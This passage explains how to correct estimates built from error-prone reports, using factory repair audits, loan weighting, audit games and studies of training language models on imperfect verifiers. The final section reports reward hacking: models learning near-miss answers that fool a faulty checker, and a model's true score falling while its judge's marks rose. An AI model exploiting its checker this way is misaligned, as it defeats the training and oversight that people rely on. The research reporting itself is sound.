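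The 740 random audits measure B's true success rate directly to within 3.6 points, while using the formula to work back from the reported rate with the same audits gives a margin of about six. The formula is useful when the error rates carry over to cases that nobody audited. Next month's repairs may be harder, but if the technicians' habits are the same, the old error rates still apply. Lee and colleagues show that the estimate stays unbiased under that kind of change, while several alternatives become biased.

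*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the formula to 65,704 pairs from different reviewers, which a language model judged as similar or not. The researchers estimated the model's error rates from only 164 pairs with known answers, where it marked 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs as similar and missed 9 of 70 similar ones. Those are good scores, but if the model had marked 5% of all pairs as similar, the corrected figure would be about 2%. Since 3 errors in 94 are compatible with a true false-positive rate from under 1% to 9%, the real share of similar pairs could be anywhere from zero to about 5%. The correction also assumes constant error rates, which the researchers list as a limitation.

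Comparisons are riskier still, because people may use one error rate for both options to save money. If the factory pooled its audits of A and B, it would find that technicians reported 38% of failures as successes (34 of every 90). With that rate, the formula gives a success rate of 42% for A and 68% for B. The correction makes the comparison worse than the raw reports did, because it widens B's false lead from 16 points to 26.

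*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same failure in a real comparison, in which language models graded biology answers from two other models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. With one of the graders, the slope was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. A correction that used shared error rates for the two models favoured the less accurate one with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring the slope for each model before trusting any corrected comparison, although doing so loses much of the saving from sharing error rates.

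### Weighting cases and modelling delay

If some outcomes are missing, the usual correction is to give each observed case a weight equal to one divided by its chance of being observed. For N cases, where yᵢ is the outcome of an observed case and πᵢ is its chance of observation, the estimated average is

(1/N) · Σ yᵢ/πᵢ

The sum covers only observed cases. The bank observes all 500 loans to people with steady work, so each gets a weight of 1. Each of the 50 random loans had a 10% chance of being observed, so each gets a weight of 10. The estimate is (450 + 25 × 10) / 1,000, or 70%, which is the true repayment rate for the whole group.

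Every kind of case must have some chance of being observed, and that chance must be known or well estimated. Among cases with the same recorded features, the chance of being observed must also not depend on the outcome. Random lending meets these conditions because the bank sets the probabilities and can record them. Dhama's recovery method for card payments has to estimate them from records, which is less reliable. Very small probabilities make the estimate unstable even when they are known exactly. If the bank makes only five random loans, each with a weight of 100, one extra default lowers the estimate for the whole group by ten points.

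Delay has a similar correction. Let d be the share of cases reported as failures by age a, and F(a) the share of eventual failures that people have reported by that age. The eventual failure rate is then

d / F(a)

In the earlier example of two repairs that both fail 10% of the time, the 30-day reports showed 8% for one and 2% for the other. Dividing these rates by their F(a) values, 0.8 and 0.2, gives 10% for both. This correction works only if F(a), which comes from older cases, still holds for new ones and every failure is eventually reported. Dividing by 0.2 also multiplies random error by five. A newly introduced repair has no older cases, so its F(a) is a guess during the period when the factory most wants to know how well the repair works.

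Training needs a correction for each case, not just for the average. *MTL-MHOL* (2026) describes a method by Yasui and colleagues that learns these corrections from past labels. Engineers choose an earlier date, compare the labels as they stood then with the labels now, and train models on the changes. They then use these models to weight recent cases. On the advertising clicks in *Delay Complexity Dimension*, a related weighting method closed only part of the gap between early and final labels.

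### Combining sources with different errors

An auditor can combine a small set of true outcomes with a large log without estimating f or m at all:

p = ȳ + λ(r_log − r_audit)

Here ȳ is the true success rate in the audit, the bracket is the difference between the reported success rates in the full log and in the audited cases, and λ determines how much to adjust for that difference. Suppose 82% of B's audited cases happen to be reported successes, compared with 80% in the full log, and 51% of the audited cases truly succeeded. With the best value of λ, about 0.63 here, the estimate drops from 51% to just under 50%.

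This method is a form of prediction-powered inference. For option B, it narrows the margin from 3.6 points to 3.1, as much as a third more inspections would. The audited cases must be a random sample of the same log, so an audit from another factory can't be used. In Fiedler's simulations, the method performed much better than the shared correction when error rates differed between models.

When several reporters assess the same case, each report can adjust the odds of success. A report of success multiplies the odds by (1 − m)/f, and a report of failure multiplies them by m/(1 − f), where m is the share of successes that the reporter calls failures and f is the share of failures that the reporter calls successes.

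For a B repair, the odds of success start at 1 to 1. Technicians write "fixed" after most failures too, so a report of "fixed" multiplies the odds by only 1/0.6, which raises the probability of success to 63%. A vibration sensor that is wrong 10% of the time in each direction would shift the estimate more because it is more reliable. If it also indicates success, the odds rise ninefold and the probability is 94%. If it indicates failure, the probability falls to 16%.

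As with majority votes, the multiplication is valid only if the reporters' errors are independent once the true outcome is fixed. Otherwise it produces unjustified confidence.

### When reporters know about the audit

People may report differently once they know someone checks their reports. Suppose a technician gets a $20 bonus for falsely reporting a job as fixed, but loses it and another $200 if an inspector finds out. Lying pays on average only if inspectors check fewer than about 9% of jobs. Randomly inspecting 10% of jobs would deter a technician who knows the odds and cares only about money.

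Deterring false reports makes the feedback more accurate, but it also puts the old estimate of the error rate out of date. Suppose a third of the false reports on option B stop. The false-success rate falls from 60% to 40%, and the reported success rate falls from 80% to 70%, although the repairs are as good as before. Correcting the new reports with the old 60% gives an estimated success rate of 25%, when the real rate is still 50%. If all the false reports stop, the same calculation gives −25%, which is impossible and so at least exposes the mistake.

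A predictable audit can be worse than none. If technicians know which jobs the inspector will visit, they can be honest about those and lie about the rest. The audit will then find no false successes, and managers will take the remaining reports at face value. Choosing which jobs to inspect after the reports are in prevents this, provided nobody can predict the choice.

Economists and computer scientists study such problems as games. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), an auditor sets a probability of checking each possible report, pays for each check and penalises anyone caught lying. The probabilities can be fixed or adapt to the overall pattern of reports, so a factory might inspect more often in months with suspiciously many "fixed" codes. In the adaptive version, the auditor commits to a rule first, and the reporters then settle on the stable response that is worst for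 the auditor. This assumption is pessimistic but sensible for organised fraud.

Fines aren't always available, and *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) studies agents who compete over many rounds without payments, under adaptive audits. One step in its proof is that under-reporting doesn't benefit agents, so they rarely do it. Both papers model rational reporters mathematically, which is weaker evidence than an experiment with real technicians or insurers would be.

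An opponent in a war is a harder case because it faces no penalty when its deception is discovered. The Serbian army lost nothing when NATO found that a burnt gun was made of logs. Inspections could have measured the deception but would not have discouraged it, and an army that learned how the inspectors worked could have built decoys to fool them. A fresh random sample still measures the current error rate after reporters adapt, whatever their motives, if it is drawn after the reports arrive and checked by a method they can't influence. Inspectors have to keep repeating the sampling because the error rate can change.

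### Training on noisy verdicts

Experiments have tested the effect of continuing to train language models on wrong feedback, mostly using reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming. Their conclusions range from "good enough" to "destructive", largely because they involve different kinds of error.

| Test | Kind of error | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Random reversal of the marks for a whole group of answers, redrawn each time | Within 1 point of clean training up to 20% reversals, and about 2 points at 30% |
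| *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* | Fixed wrong answer keys, from the model's most common mistake | Close to clean training up to 30% in most settings |
| Zhu and Kang | Fixed wrong answer keys, from a model's own mistakes | Loss of 1.5 points at 10% wrong keys, rising to 9.8 at 100% |
| Zhu and Kang | Human errors in 62% of database questions | Loss of 5.7 to 12.1 points |
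| Egashira and colleagues | Acceptance of wrong answers with a particular feature | Learning stalled or collapsed for features the model could exploit |

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) reports the mildest result. The researchers trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem, and the researchers sometimes reversed the marks for the whole group. If this happens with probability q, the average update is 1 − 2q times the correct one, so at 20% it has the right direction and 60% of the correct size. They redrew the marks whenever a problem came up again, so the errors tended to cancel out. The confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so a modest loss is possible.

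Plesner and colleagues say this doesn't cover a checker that keeps making the same mistakes. When they replaced the program that ran the tests with a small language model, the trained model's best true score was 0.70, compared with 0.90 when the marking was accurate. Its true score later fell while the marks the small model gave it kept rising. With a larger language model as the judge, the best score was 0.87. They did only one run with each judge.

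Errors in a fixed answer key don't cancel out, because the model is trained on the same wrong answer each time a problem is repeated. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) nevertheless found little damage in most settings when up to 30% of the answers were wrong. Qwen tolerated as much as 70% on mathematics and science problems, but on graph problems it got worse at 50%, as did Llama.

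Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that some earlier work looked reassuring because its "wrong" answer keys were partly right. They rechecked one widely cited set and removed 16.4% of it, leaving only wrong keys. Training on these lowered performance by 8 to 10 points compared with correct keys. They found no safe error rate, but a 10% rate lowered performance by only 1.5 points, so at low rates the disagreement is partly about what counts as "close" to the results with correct keys.

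Zhu and Kang's database experiment is closer to ordinary working conditions, because nobody planted the errors. They checked 600 questions from a public training set, found mistakes in 372 and corrected them. All five models they trained did better on the corrected version. They also tried a mathematical correction for wrong marks, but it didn't recover the lost accuracy, even on the synthetic keys, where they gave it the true error rate. The correction assumes that errors are equally likely on every question, whereas these errors followed the model's misconceptions.

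*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) includes another version of the "python" and "Certainly" arithmetic experiments described earlier, in which the checker accepted wrong answers close to the right one. The false-success rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 of the 500 training steps, as the model learned to produce near misses. A rate measured in an audit before training would soon have been far too low. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at the start but did more harm, apparently by pushing the model to overestimate or underestimate.

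False failures were easier to overcome. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

Egashira and colleagues also tested something like an audit by switching to a perfect checker at regular intervals. Using it for one step in ten was enough to restart learning where training would otherwise have stalled, but where training would have collapsed, it was needed for every second step. In most cases, the model kept producing the feature that fooled the faulty checker, alongside correct reasoning.

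Knowing a checker's error rates can help correct its feedback when the errors fit the correction method's assumptions. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a checker rejected correct answers because of their format. Sending about 10% of the rejections to a small second checker gave a running estimate of how often this happened, and correcting for it raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. But they found no method shown to handle random, systematic and exploitable errors together. The evidence is also narrow, because 44 of the 46 training studies in their review used a Qwen model.

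In one study from their review, a model learned from its own majority answers. Correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted which problems to label, but not when they chose them at random. A random sample is the right way to measure an error rate. But if only a limited number of checks is possible, it may be better to use some of them to repair the model where it is most likely to be wrong, and to exclude those cases from the error-rate estimate.
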